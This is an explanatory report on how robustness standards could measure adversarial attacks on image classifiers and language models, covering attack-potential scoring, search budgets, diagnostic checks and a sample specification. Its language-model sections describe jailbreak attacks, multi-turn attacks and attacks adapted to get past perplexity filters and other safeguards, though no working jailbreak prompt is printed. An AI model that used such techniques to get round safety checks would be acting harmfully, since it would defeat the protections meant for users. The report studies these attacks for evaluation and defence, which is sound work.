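The definition of success therefore has to include a rate or a specific result. It might require the attacker to make a car misread a particular stop sign from most approach angles, or to change the label of at least 30% of a set of images. The second definition would connect effort to robust accuracy, because the laboratory could report how much effort it takes to bring accuracy below 70%. The 44% network falls below that threshold immediately, and the better network is at about 70%.

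### The rare-architecture problem

The effort needed to break a model also depends on what other people have already worked out. ENISA counts an attacker who can follow an available procedure as proficient. Someone who has to adapt a complex attack to a new target, or implement one from a newly published paper, counts as an expert. The two levels differ by 3 points, not counting any points for extra time.

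The table applies ENISA's smartcard points to two hypothetical image classifiers that are equally easy to fool once someone has the right attack. Their developers keep the weights and design within small teams, so ENISA would class them as sensitive information. One classifier is an ordinary ReLU network that can be attacked with published code. The other has a rare architecture, and an expert needs more than a month to develop an attack on it.

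| | ReLU network | Rare architecture, no published attack | Rare architecture, after someone releases working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to develop the attack | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Sensitive knowledge | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeating the attack with standard equipment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 17 | 10 |
| Level | No rating | Basic | No rating |

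The rare architecture reaches Basic because few people have studied it, and loses the rating as soon as someone releases code, even though the model hasn't changed. If the weights of both models were public, the totals would be 6, 13 and 6, all too low for a rating. The model would be unrated even if attacking it took a month of expert work, which is another reason not to reuse the smartcard thresholds for image recognition.

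The 17 points can be defended as correct when the laboratory has actually developed the attack. A real attacker would also have to spend a month on the rare model, and attack potential is supposed to measure that effort. The rating is then accurate now, but it may stop being accurate during the product's lifetime.

That argument is much weaker when the laboratory has found no attack, because nobody may have looked in the right place. The proposal would make such an oversight more likely, because at the highest level it directs the laboratory to methods that have broken the same defence or a similar one, and an unusual design may not closely resemble any published defence. A laboratory relying on published attacks in late 2019 could easily have accepted the 50% accuracy that Xiao and colleagues reported for k-winners-take-all, a few months before the adaptive attack reduced it to almost zero.

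This example shows how the problem could arise, but a laboratory would not necessarily have made the mistake. ENISA encourages laboratories to search for new attacks as well as use known ones, and a skilled evaluator might have thought of averaging the gradients, so the risk depends on how much original work the laboratory does.

It also gives suppliers an incentive to choose an obscure design, which could raise a rating more easily than making the model robust, and then to keep researchers away from it. An ENISA rule limits this incentive for existing attacks. After a date set by the certification body, the time and expertise that went into developing an attack no longer add points to the rating. In the example, the rule would remove most of the rare model's advantage once the attack was well established, but it can't remove an advantage that exists because nobody has developed the attack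 yet.

### Fixed-time evaluation

A laboratory could instead spend the same amount of time on every model. CEN's *Fixed time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2021), the enquiry draft of EN 17640, describes evaluations with time and workload set in advance. CEN designed it for all three levels of the Cybersecurity Act. A certification scheme's operator chooses the evaluation tasks, which can include penetration testing, and sets parameters such as the number of days for each. CEN contrasts this with evaluations under ISO/IEC 15408 and 18045, which can run considerably longer than planned.

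Attack potential estimates how much effort an attack would require, while a fixed-time evaluation limits how much effort the evaluator may put in. The two can be used together, and the draft of EN 17640 has an annex on calculating attack potential, with a default table that a scheme can adapt.

A fixed period makes the cost predictable and treats suppliers alike, but it can make the measurement less equal for unusual models. Suppose an evaluator has ten days for each of the two classifiers in the example. The evaluator breaks the ReLU network with published code on the first day, leaving nine days to look for stronger attacks. An attack on the rare architecture takes more than a month to develop, so the evaluation ends without one, and the rare model may pass even though it is just as easy to fool.

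When an attacker runs out of time, the input normally counts as a success for the model, so time limits favor architectures that are hard to attack. In formal verification, a cautious standard counts unresolved inputs as failures, and time limits then penalize architectures that are hard to verify.

According to ENISA's smartcard guidance, evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a card, but they rate the time that the easiest attack would need rather than the time they spent. They can extrapolate from a partial attack to a longer one if their measurements support it. An evaluator of an image classifier could extrapolate in a similar way if the loss was still rising steadily when the time ran out. A flat loss would give no basis for extrapolation, and with masked gradients the loss may be flat from the start.

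A scheme could also use the parameters in EN 17640 to allow more days for testing designs with few published attacks. This would reduce the advantage of obscure designs but make novel products more expensive to certify. Someone would also have to decide how unusual a design is, so the length of the test would still depend on the architecture, even if the standard's wording did not.

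## Language models: budgets in queries, text and computation

A language model writes free text rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input designed to get a harmful answer anyway. Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. This rate corresponds to 1 − M, the share of inputs that do not survive the attack.

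### Why an image norm does not carry over

A norm suits images because pixel values are numbers on a common scale, and small changes to them leave the picture looking the same. Text has no such scale. Changing "stable" to "unstable" adds two letters and reverses the meaning of a medical report, while rewriting the whole report may leave its meaning intact. Language models convert text into numbers internally, but each model learns its own conversion, so the same limit on those numbers would allow different changes to the text in different models.

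A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble the original request either. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) describes inputs ranging from gibberish to persuasive prose. Researchers have compared jailbreaks by fluency, length, number of queries and running time, often using different measures for different attacks. An evaluator can limit any of these, but how much the limit allows may depend on the model under test.

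### Length limits and tokenisers

Evaluators often limit added text by its number of tokens, the pieces into which a model's tokeniser splits text. One tokeniser may keep "unbelievable" whole, while another splits it into three. Boreiko and colleagues tested models with vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens (Llama 2), 128,000 (Llama 3) and 256,000 (Gemma). A larger vocabulary usually contains longer pieces, so the same token limit allows more text.

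It also gives the attacker more combinations to choose from. For 20 added tokens:

32,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰

256,128²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁸

The two budgets differ, but the second model isn't 10¹⁸ times easier to attack, because any search tries only a tiny fraction of the combinations. A limit in characters would allow the same text for every model, although a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter.

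Robustness also depends on where the text is added. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained spam classifiers of several sizes to resist text added at the end of an email, but none reliably resisted text added at the beginning.

### The N-gram perplexity threat model

Boreiko and colleagues limit how unnatural the text may be. They use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to some language model. Instead of the model under test, they use a table of how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. Such pairs are N-grams with N = 2. The probability that token b follows token a is

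P(b | a) = number of times b follows a / number of times a occurs

They add one to every pair's count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. Eight tokens in a row contain seven pairs, and their perplexity is

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

An input stays within the budget if every run of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. This allows a run to contain one very rare pair of tokens, but not a string of them. For example, if six of a run's seven pairs of adjacent tokens have a probability of 1 in 100 and the seventh 1 in a billion, the perplexity is only (10²¹)^(1/7) = 1,000.

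The table uses Llama 2's tokeniser for every model, so a given text always gets the same perplexity. If each tested model computed the perplexity, a sentence could be within the budget for one model but not for another.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. Without the limit, the strongest attack, PRS, succeeded on 89% of requests on average. The limit blocked all of PRS's original inputs, but a version adapted to the limit still succeeded on 82%. The other four attacks averaged between 10% and 28% without the limit, and their averages fell by at most 4 points with it.

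The limit affected some models much more than others. It lowered the share of requests on which PRS succeeded from 95% to 80% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 94% to 91% for Llama 3.2 3B. Two models that had seemed almost equally vulnerable were now 11 points apart. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the choice of text budget could affect comparisons between newer models in the same way.

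Whether a standard should require attacks to use natural-sounding text depends on the system. An attacker who can send gibberish has no reason to write fluently, but Boreiko and colleagues argue that perplexity filters are an established defence, so attacks often have to pass one. Their limit also favours English, rejecting 0.3% of the requests in English, 29.0% in German translation and 68.7% in Finnish. A test with this limit would therefore miss many weaknesses that a Finnish-speaking attacker could find.

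### Computation and model size

Computation seems a neutral unit because evaluators can count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), whatever the hardware. Boreiko and colleagues use a common estimate for running a model:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

Processing 500 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹² FLOPs on a model with 7 billion parameters and ten times as many on one with 70 billion. If the attacker has the same FLOP budget for both, it can make only a tenth as many attempts on the larger model, which may look more robust just because each attempt takes more computation.

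A defence can also increase the computation an attack needs without making the attack less successful. Boreiko and colleagues compared their N-gram limit with one that uses the tested model's own perplexity, on 50 requests to Llama 2 7B. Adapted versions of PRS succeeded on 62% of requests under both limits, but the median computation was 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs under the N-gram limit and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ under the other. A budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs would make the second limit look much stronger. Boreiko and colleagues call this a false sense of robustness. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that making attacks take longer does not make an image classifier more robust.

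A measure in FLOPs also leaves out work done in advance. Looking up a ready-made jailbreak counts as zero FLOPs, however much computation went into finding it. Ratings of attack potential, by contrast, cover both developing an attack and repeating it.

Howe and colleagues correct for size by dividing the cost of an attack by the cost of training the model. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If an attack only queries the model and processes k tokens in total, the ratio is

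2Nk / 6ND = k / 3D

Model size cancels out, but the amount of training data does not. The Pythia models were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so an equal ratio lets the attacker process the same number of tokens on each. For the Qwen2.5 family, Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion training tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the larger ones, so an equal ratio lets the attacker process 71% more tokens on the smallest model. Developers often don't publish the amount of training data, which would make this correction hard to use in a standard.

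The effect of size on robustness itself is less clear. Larger Pythia models needed more attack steps to reach a given success rate, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. Larger models in both families always took more FLOPs to attack. The larger Qwen2.5 models therefore have an advantage when attacks are measured in FLOPs, but it mostly disappears when they are measured in steps.

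Most of these models were text classifiers without safety training. On the spam detection task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Among chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had probably received safety training, larger models resisted harmful requests better. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise attributes recent improvements mainly to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models.

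### Repeated attempts

Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 2% and K = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

A model's average success rate for single attempts is not enough to predict its rate for many. The table compares three hypothetical models.

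| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 4% for half of the requests, 0% for the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| 100% for one request in 20, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The third model has the highest success rate after one attempt and by far the lowest after 100. Both rankings are correct, because one measures success on a single attempt and the other measures success within 100. With unlimited attempts, any request with a nonzero chance of success would eventually succeed. For such a model, the number of attempts is therefore part of the quantity being measured, whereas the number of PGD steps affects only how well the test measures it.

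*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies published comparisons that ignore this difference. In one, a new attack that could use the best of 392 responses to each request had a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, while an established attack with a single response had 31%. Over 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 98% chance of at least one success.

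They also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak technique and generated 50 responses to each. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88%, though with a different judge. In a related experiment, the success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% at most settings of the model's randomness, while the rate for 49 attempts rose with more randomness. A test therefore has to fix the randomness setting or use the one in the deployed product.

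An attempt can also be a conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single-message attacks and with attacks spread over several turns. Using several turns instead of one message raised the success rate from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, but lowered it by 34.7 points for Nova Lite. A limit on queries has to specify whether a ten-turn conversation counts as one query or ten.

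### When success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires the rates to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. A rate for one attempt and a rate for 392 attempts fail this condition. Measurement validity requires each rate to accurately estimate its own quantity.

Accuracy is harder to achieve than with images because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. An image classifier's label either matches the correct one or doesn't. For language models, evaluators usually leave the decision to another model, called a judge. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

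measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

where t is the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the judge is 80% accurate on two systems, both with a true success rate of 50%. The values of t and f below follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
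| Harmful answers recognised (t) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers called harmful (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

B looks 14 points worse only because the judge makes different errors on its answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which earlier researchers' judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

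Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy for image models but not for language models, because a judge that calls harmless answers harmful can make a language model look less robust than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and correcting for large differences.

The requests can be invalid too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from one published test and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case.

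### What the MLCommons benchmark fixes

MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, has tried to standardise many of these choices. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. For text, it fixes:

- 1,200 harmful requests in 12 categories
- a set of known techniques for rewriting them
- a single message per attack
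- one judge for all systems, both with and without the attacks
- five grades, defined relative to reference systems

The main result is the resilience gap, the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share under attack. Systems can rank differently by this gap than by their results under attack, as with the performance drop in the ISO/IEC draft, but MLCommons also reports both shares. None of the 39 models MLCommons tested scored as well under attack as without one.

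This procedure does not depend on a model's tokeniser, gradients or size, because the evaluator only submits and reads text. But it leaves out attacks that search for a weakness in the particular model, so it measures resistance only to known techniques. Some of those techniques use unusual formats or less common languages. A less capable model may score higher because it can't read them and gives a harmless answer.

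The score also depends on the mix of attacks. Suppose one attack succeeds on half of the requests and nine others never succeed. Across all ten attacks, 95% of responses are safe, but an attacker who tries all ten gets a harmful answer to half of the requests. The score would be 50% if a request counted as safe only when every attack on it failed, which is the rule AutoAttack applies to images.

Version 0.5 is a draft, and MLCommons publishes its results without naming the systems. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5.

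### The model or the deployed system

MLCommons grades a "system under test", which may include a model and whatever the provider adds to it, such as instructions that the user doesn't see, filters on incoming messages and other models that check the answers. Boreiko and colleagues gave all their models the same safety instruction by default. Under PRS, Gemma 7B was the most robust of their ten models, partly because it often began to comply and then refused, which it did only when it had the safety instruction.

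Testing the whole system makes sense when users can reach the model only through it. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also sets its requirements for systems. Safeguards can have a large effect. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models with their safeguards. It found no general jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. A dollar estimate combines several kinds of effort in one unit, but if it includes the price of queries, a provider could improve its result by charging more.

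A system's robustness score doesn't apply to the model inside it. A provider can change a filter without retraining the model, and anyone who downloads the model's weights can run the model without the filter. A test of the model alone is therefore necessary when the weights are public or when other companies will build their own systems around the model.

Like components that mislead gradient attacks, filters can make a model look more robust than it is. Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity filter reduced PRS's success rate from 89% to zero until they adapted the attack. A test without the adapted attack would have rated all ten models as perfectly robust. Outside evaluators who can't see a filter may find it harder to adapt an attack to it, so keeping the filter secret can increase both protection and the measurement gap.

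## The parameters a standard would need to fix

Each of the seven cases specifies only some parts of a robustness test, and architecture affects the score mainly through the parts left unspecified.

| Case | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Where architecture returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC and European drafts | Misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change, with a threshold set in advance | Norm, size, attack and effort | The chosen attack may suit some models better than others |
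| Activation-function experiments | Data, perturbation limit and test attack within each study | Training details such as weight decay | Training finds better weights with some functions than with others |
| Adaptive attacks | Perturbation budget | The attack itself | The evaluator has to work out which gradient to follow |
| AutoAttack | Four attacks and their settings | How to test the models it cannot handle | The attacks need usable gradients and enough class scores |
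| Proofs | The property and the region of inputs | Verifier and time limit | Some networks are harder to prove robust |
| ISO/IEC 25959 proposal | Five factors of attacker effort | Point values and the definition of success | Rare designs have fewer published attacks |
| Language-model benchmark (MLCommons) | Requests, known attacks and judge | Attacks that search for one model's weaknesses | Weaker models may not understand an attack, and the judge may err more on some models |

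### System boundary and preprocessing

A deployed image classifier often includes more than a neural network. Software may resize or compress the image first, and a filter may reject suspicious images. The specification has to state which of these parts belong to the tested system and at what point the attacker may change the input.

A standard would need to specify the system to be attacked, because an evaluator may otherwise attack a different system from the one in use. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes an evaluation in which the evaluators removed a model's built-in JPEG compression and attacked what remained. An adversarial perturbation found this way may not survive compression, so the complete model can look more robust than it is.

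The boundary also affects the size of the permitted change. Many classifiers rescale pixel values by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a limit of 8/255 applied after rescaling allows a change of only 2/255 in the original picture. The same nominal limit would then allow different changes to the original picture for two models that divide by different standard deviations.

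The specification should limit the share of unaltered images that a system with a filter may reject, for example to 5%, because nobody can fool a system that rejects every image.

### Perturbation set and units

Two scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same norm and perturbation size, and the size must be stated with units. Under the L2 norm, the effect of a given perturbation size also depends on the size of the image. If each of an image's n values changes by c, the L2 size of the change is c × √n, so the same L2 size corresponds to a smaller change per value in a larger image.

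| | 32 × 32 colour image | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values (n) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √n | 55.4 | 388.0 |
| L2 limit | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Equal change to every value | 2.3 pixel levels | 2.3 pixel levels |

A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, so its L2 limit has to be √49, or seven, times as large to allow the same average change per value. Scionis and colleagues use the customary limits of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. Seven times the CIFAR-10 limit would be 3.5, so a limit of 3.0 allows about 14% less change per value.

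The image size at which the limit is applied matters even when two models classify the same pictures. Many vision transformers expect 224 × 224 images, so a developer may enlarge each CIFAR-10 picture sevenfold in both directions. If the evaluator applies the limit of 0.5 after the enlargement, the attacker can change each value by only a seventh as much on average, and the transformer looks more robust. Applying the limit to the original picture avoids this error.

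Two tests that allow the same average change can differ in difficulty, because an attacker can concentrate the change in a few values. An L2 limit of 3.5 lets the attacker move 12 values across their full range, while a limit of 0.5 is too small to move even one value that far.

### Budgets calibrated on reference models

No such conversion exists between a change in pixel values and, say, simulated fog. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, OpenAI, 2019) dealt with this problem by measuring how hard each type of change is for a set of reference models. The method tests a classifier on types of attack it was not trained to resist. The six types are L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise.

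They set the sizes for each type as follows:

1. Adversarially train several networks against that type of attack, each at a different size.
2. Take as the minimum the largest size at which such a network does about as well as an ordinary network does on unaltered images. For their 100-class version of ImageNet, this meant within 3 points of 87%.
3. Take as the maximum the smallest size that either pushes an adversarially trained network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
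4. Double the size repeatedly from the minimum to the maximum, and record the best accuracy that any of the trained networks achieves at each size.
5. Keep the six sizes whose recorded accuracies best match those for an L-infinity attack.

The six sizes of fog are then roughly as hard for the reference networks as the six sizes of L-infinity change. A model's score for one type of attack is

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the reference accuracies)

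UAR stands for Unforeseen Attack Robustness. If the reference accuracies add up to 360 and the model's to 216, the score is 60. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as networks trained specifically against that attack.

The calibration works only if the reference networks are robust. OpenAI's summary of the method, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), explains that an attack with a large budget uses all of it only against strong defences. An undefended network fails after a tiny change, so testing on one shows little about what a larger budget permits.

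Kang and colleagues' results are a good reason to test more than one kind of change. When they raised the L-infinity limit used in training from 8 to 32 pixel levels, the model's L-infinity score rose from 82.6 to 88.1, but its average score on the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8.

But the calibration ties the test to the architecture and training of the reference models. Kang and colleagues used ResNet-50 for ImageNet and ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10, and recommend keeping the values from these models when testing other architectures. Replacing ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 can raise its measured robust accuracy by eight points, so a different activation function in the reference models could have produced different sizes and scores.

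For a single attack at fixed sizes, the reference accuracies scale every model's total by the same factor, so they can't change the ranking. They can change the average over six attacks, because an attack with a lower reference accuracy gets more weight. The choice of sizes can also change a ranking, as the choice of ε does under AutoAttack.

A standard could publish the sizes as plain numbers without mentioning ResNet. Its wording would then be independent of architecture and the test would stay stable, but the numbers would still reflect what was difficult for one family of networks in 2019.

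### Attacker access

The specification should state whether the attacker can see the weights, the gradients, the score for every class, or only the final label. Square Attack, for example, requires class scores, so it cannot run on a system that returns only a label.

A standard would need to fix how much access the attacker has to the model, because this can change which design looks more robust. *ARBiBench* (2023) compares ordinary 32-bit networks with binarised ones, which store weights and activations as single bits, using seven binarisation methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The binarised networks were more robust under black-box attacks, but the results were different under white-box attacks. If the standard allowed either kind of test, a supplier of binarised networks would have a reason to choose a black-box one.

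Full access should also include the right to use black-box methods, which sometimes find failures that gradient attacks miss.

### Search budget and its unit

A standard would need to fix the search budget, because otherwise an evaluator can raise a model's score by stopping the search early. The unit used for the budget determines which models are tested more thoroughly. If one model needs 3 billion arithmetic operations for each gradient step and a larger one needs 30 billion, a budget set in operations allows ten times as many steps against the smaller model, while a budget set in steps allows the same number against both.

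| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps under a limit of 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| Computation under that limit | 300 billion operations | 3 trillion operations |
| Steps under a limit of 300 billion operations | 100 | 10 |

If a standard limits computation, a larger model faces far fewer attack steps than a smaller one, which can inflate its score considerably. Limiting steps is therefore better for estimating robust accuracy, even though large models then take more computation to test. A computation limit is more natural for estimating the resources an attack would require.

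A step takes more computation in some attacks than in others, so Cinà and colleagues count passes through the model rather than steps. Their software wraps the model in a counter that stops the attack at the limit and returns the best altered image found so far. The counter requires no change to the attack's code, so a laboratory could apply it to any attack.

A standard should fix the maximum number of passes an attack may use, not the number it does use. An attack can stop working on an image once it finds a failure, so it usually uses more passes on robust models. Scionis and colleagues report that the number of passes AutoAttack used under the L-infinity norm ranged from 192 to 6,691 across 13 models they had set aside for testing.

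The specification also has to define what counts as one pass for systems that run a network repeatedly. A spiking network may run for several time steps to classify one image, and a smoothed classifier may run its network on 100,000 noisy copies of the image. Counting one run of the complete system as one pass gives the attacker the same number of attempts on each design.

### Loss and output form

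An attack that uses only cross-entropy loss can greatly overstate the robustness of a network with large logits. The targeted DLR loss corrects this, but it needs at least four classes.

The difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct logit is a useful second loss because it works even when there are only two classes. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies this difference by 100, but L-infinity PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so its steps stay the same. A standard could require one attack with cross-entropy and another with the logit difference, and count an image as a failure if either attack succeeds.

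The test specification also has to define what the system outputs. A classifier that returns one label, a detector that draws boxes around several objects, and a chatbot need different definitions of an error, so a single loss can't be used for all three.

### Rule for adaptation and convergence checks

It is safer to run the same diagnostic checks on every model, and adapt the attack when one gives a warning, than to rely on a list of unusual architectures. A network with an ordinary architecture can still mislead an attack because of how it was trained. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites research in which TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, masked gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates.

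Pintor and colleagues propose six such checks, each with a correction:

| Warning sign | How the evaluator detects it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Replace the problematic component's slope with an approximation |
| Rough loss | At 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs from its original value by at least 10% on average | Average over the model's random draws or over nearby inputs |
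| Lost success | The attack finds a harmful image but ends on a harmless one | Keep the best image from the whole run |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Poor substitute | The altered image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Build a substitute or loss that covers every component |
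| Stuck search | The attack fails even without a limit on the change | Change the loss |

As an example of the convergence check, suppose an attack's best loss so far rises from 1.0 to 4.0 during a run and is 3.94 ten steps before the end. The last ten steps produced 0.06 of the 3.0 increase, or 2%, so the attack needs to run longer.

The first two checks need only a small random sample of images, so an evaluator can run them before the full attack, which takes more computation. The third detects a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries, so a standard should name a version of the code as well as an attack.

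The last two corrections require judgement, and Pintor and colleagues accept that these are hard to automate. They also warn that a different attack may still do better even when none of the checks detects a problem.

### The planted-weakness check

Another way to test an attack is to run it on a model with a known weakness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify the model slightly so that every tested image has an adversarial version within the perturbation budget. If the attack can't find these versions, its failure on the original model is little evidence that the model is robust.

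For a classifier whose last layer is linear, the procedure for each image is:

1. Draw 999 random altered versions from well inside the budget and one from a corner of it, where every pixel value has changed by the maximum.
2. Run all of these images through the network's existing layers, except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the original image and the 999 inner versions one label and the corner version another. Skip the image if no such layer separates them perfectly.
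4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have about the same range as the original ones.
5. Run the original attack on the modified model and record whether it finds any permitted change that produces the second label.

The corner version is a permitted change, so a harmful input always exists. The attack's test score is the share of images on which it finds one, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also try a random search with a similar number of queries. If the random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the planted weaknesses are too easy to find.

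When the check was applied to 13 published defences using 512 CIFAR-10 images, the original attacks on 11 of them failed it. One attack found only 4% of the planted weaknesses because the evaluators had let some of the network's normalisation settings change while the attack was running. Fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised that figure to 100%. The corrected attack also reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

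The original evaluation of k-winners-take-all was also among the 11, so the planted-weakness check would have caught a problem that comparing black-box and white-box scores had missed.

The other two original evaluations passed even though they were flawed. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The modified model always labels the starting image correctly, so the check can't reveal this error. In the other, random search found more than 75% of the planted weaknesses, and the authors could not make the task harder.

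An attack can also substantially reduce a defence's accuracy without passing the test. Four of the stronger attacks did this, scoring below 0.95, so even stronger attacks may exist.

The check is useful for a standard because it tests the attack on nearly the same model the evaluator wants to assess. It works with gradient, black-box and transfer attacks, and its instructions do not depend on the layers before the last. But a classifier that compares an image with its nearest neighbours would need a different version, and Zimmermann and colleagues say that some architectures may make such a version impossible. They also had to write a separate version for systems that reject suspicious images.

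An evaluator should not use the test score as an estimate of q, the share of vulnerable inputs that an attack finds, to correct a robustness score. The planted weaknesses lie at random corners of the budget and may be easier or harder to find than the model's own.

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest difficulty setting and easing it until the attack finds nearly every planted weakness. An evaluator who wants a pass could ease it too far, so a standard should also set a maximum success rate for random search.

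### Randomness and numerical precision

For a randomised classifier, as for a chat model, the specification has to state the number of attempts. If the classifier labels an image correctly with 90% probability, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one error.

A standard should also fix how many draws the attack averages its gradient over. Talluri suggests at least 50 draws per evaluation of a randomised defence, more than the 10 or 20 per gradient in some earlier attacks. The final score should come from new draws.

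The numerical precision of both the model and the altered image matters. ISO/IEC (2025) does not specify how to attack a network after developers convert it to different arithmetic. An evaluator can search for harmful changes on a higher-precision copy if they then test those changes on the deployed version.

Attacks usually change pixel values by fractions of a level, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. Rounding moves each value by up to half a level. For a CIFAR-10 image, this can increase the L2 size of the change by as much as 0.11, more than a fifth of the usual limit of 0.5. Rounding can also undo an attack that barely succeeds. The evaluator should therefore save the altered image, measure the change again and test the system on the saved image.

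### Test sample and pass threshold

A robustness score also has a sampling error, because the test images are only a sample of the images that the system might receive. If p is the measured robust accuracy and n is the number of images, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% robust accuracy, this gives an interval of ±3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images and ±1.0 with 10,000.

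A comparison of two models can be more precise if both are tested on the same images. Suppose that, under attack, both models classify 470 of 1,000 images correctly, only model A is correct on 30, only model B is correct on 60, and neither is correct on 440. A scores 50% and B scores 53%.

If each model were tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the 95% interval for the three-point difference would extend about 4.4 points either way, so chance could easily explain B's lead. Testing both models on the same images narrows the interval to about 1.9 points either way, because only the 90 images on which the models disagree add uncertainty. An image that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the scores are compared. Using the same images would not help if the models' failures were unrelated.

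These intervals do not account for the measurement gap. Testing a million images with a weak attack would give a very precise overestimate of robustness. The evaluator should also draw the sample before the test and keep it separate from the images that developers used to train or select the model.

The pass threshold depends on the application, and the ISO/IEC draft rightly requires organisations to set it in advance. But a weak attack can produce a false pass, so the verdict should also depend on how strong the attack was.

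An "inconclusive" verdict is useful when the evaluator cannot show that the attack was strong enough. Without that option, the evaluator would have to either fail a model because its unusual design weakened the attack or pass a model that a stronger attack might break. But a buyer or regulator still needs a decision, and would probably have to treat an inconclusive model as not yet approved. Suppliers of novel architectures would therefore face higher testing costs.

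### A sample specification

The following specification is an illustration for a classifier that sorts 32 × 32 colour images into ten classes. It does not come from an existing standard, and its numerical limits are examples.

**Common core**

| Parameter | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The complete classifier, from the stored 8-bit image to the final label, in its deployed arithmetic |
| Permitted changes | Up to 8 pixel levels per value, measured on the saved image |
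| Attacker access | Full access to weights, code and training data, but no advance knowledge of random draws |
| Test sample | 10,000 images that the developers have not used; an image that the system mislabels without an attack counts as a failure |
| Gradient attack | PGD with cross-entropy and with the logit difference, each with 5 starts of 200 steps |
| Black-box attack | Square Attack with 5,000 queries |
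| Minimum search budget | Up to 9,000 passes per image, not counting extra runs needed for averaging |
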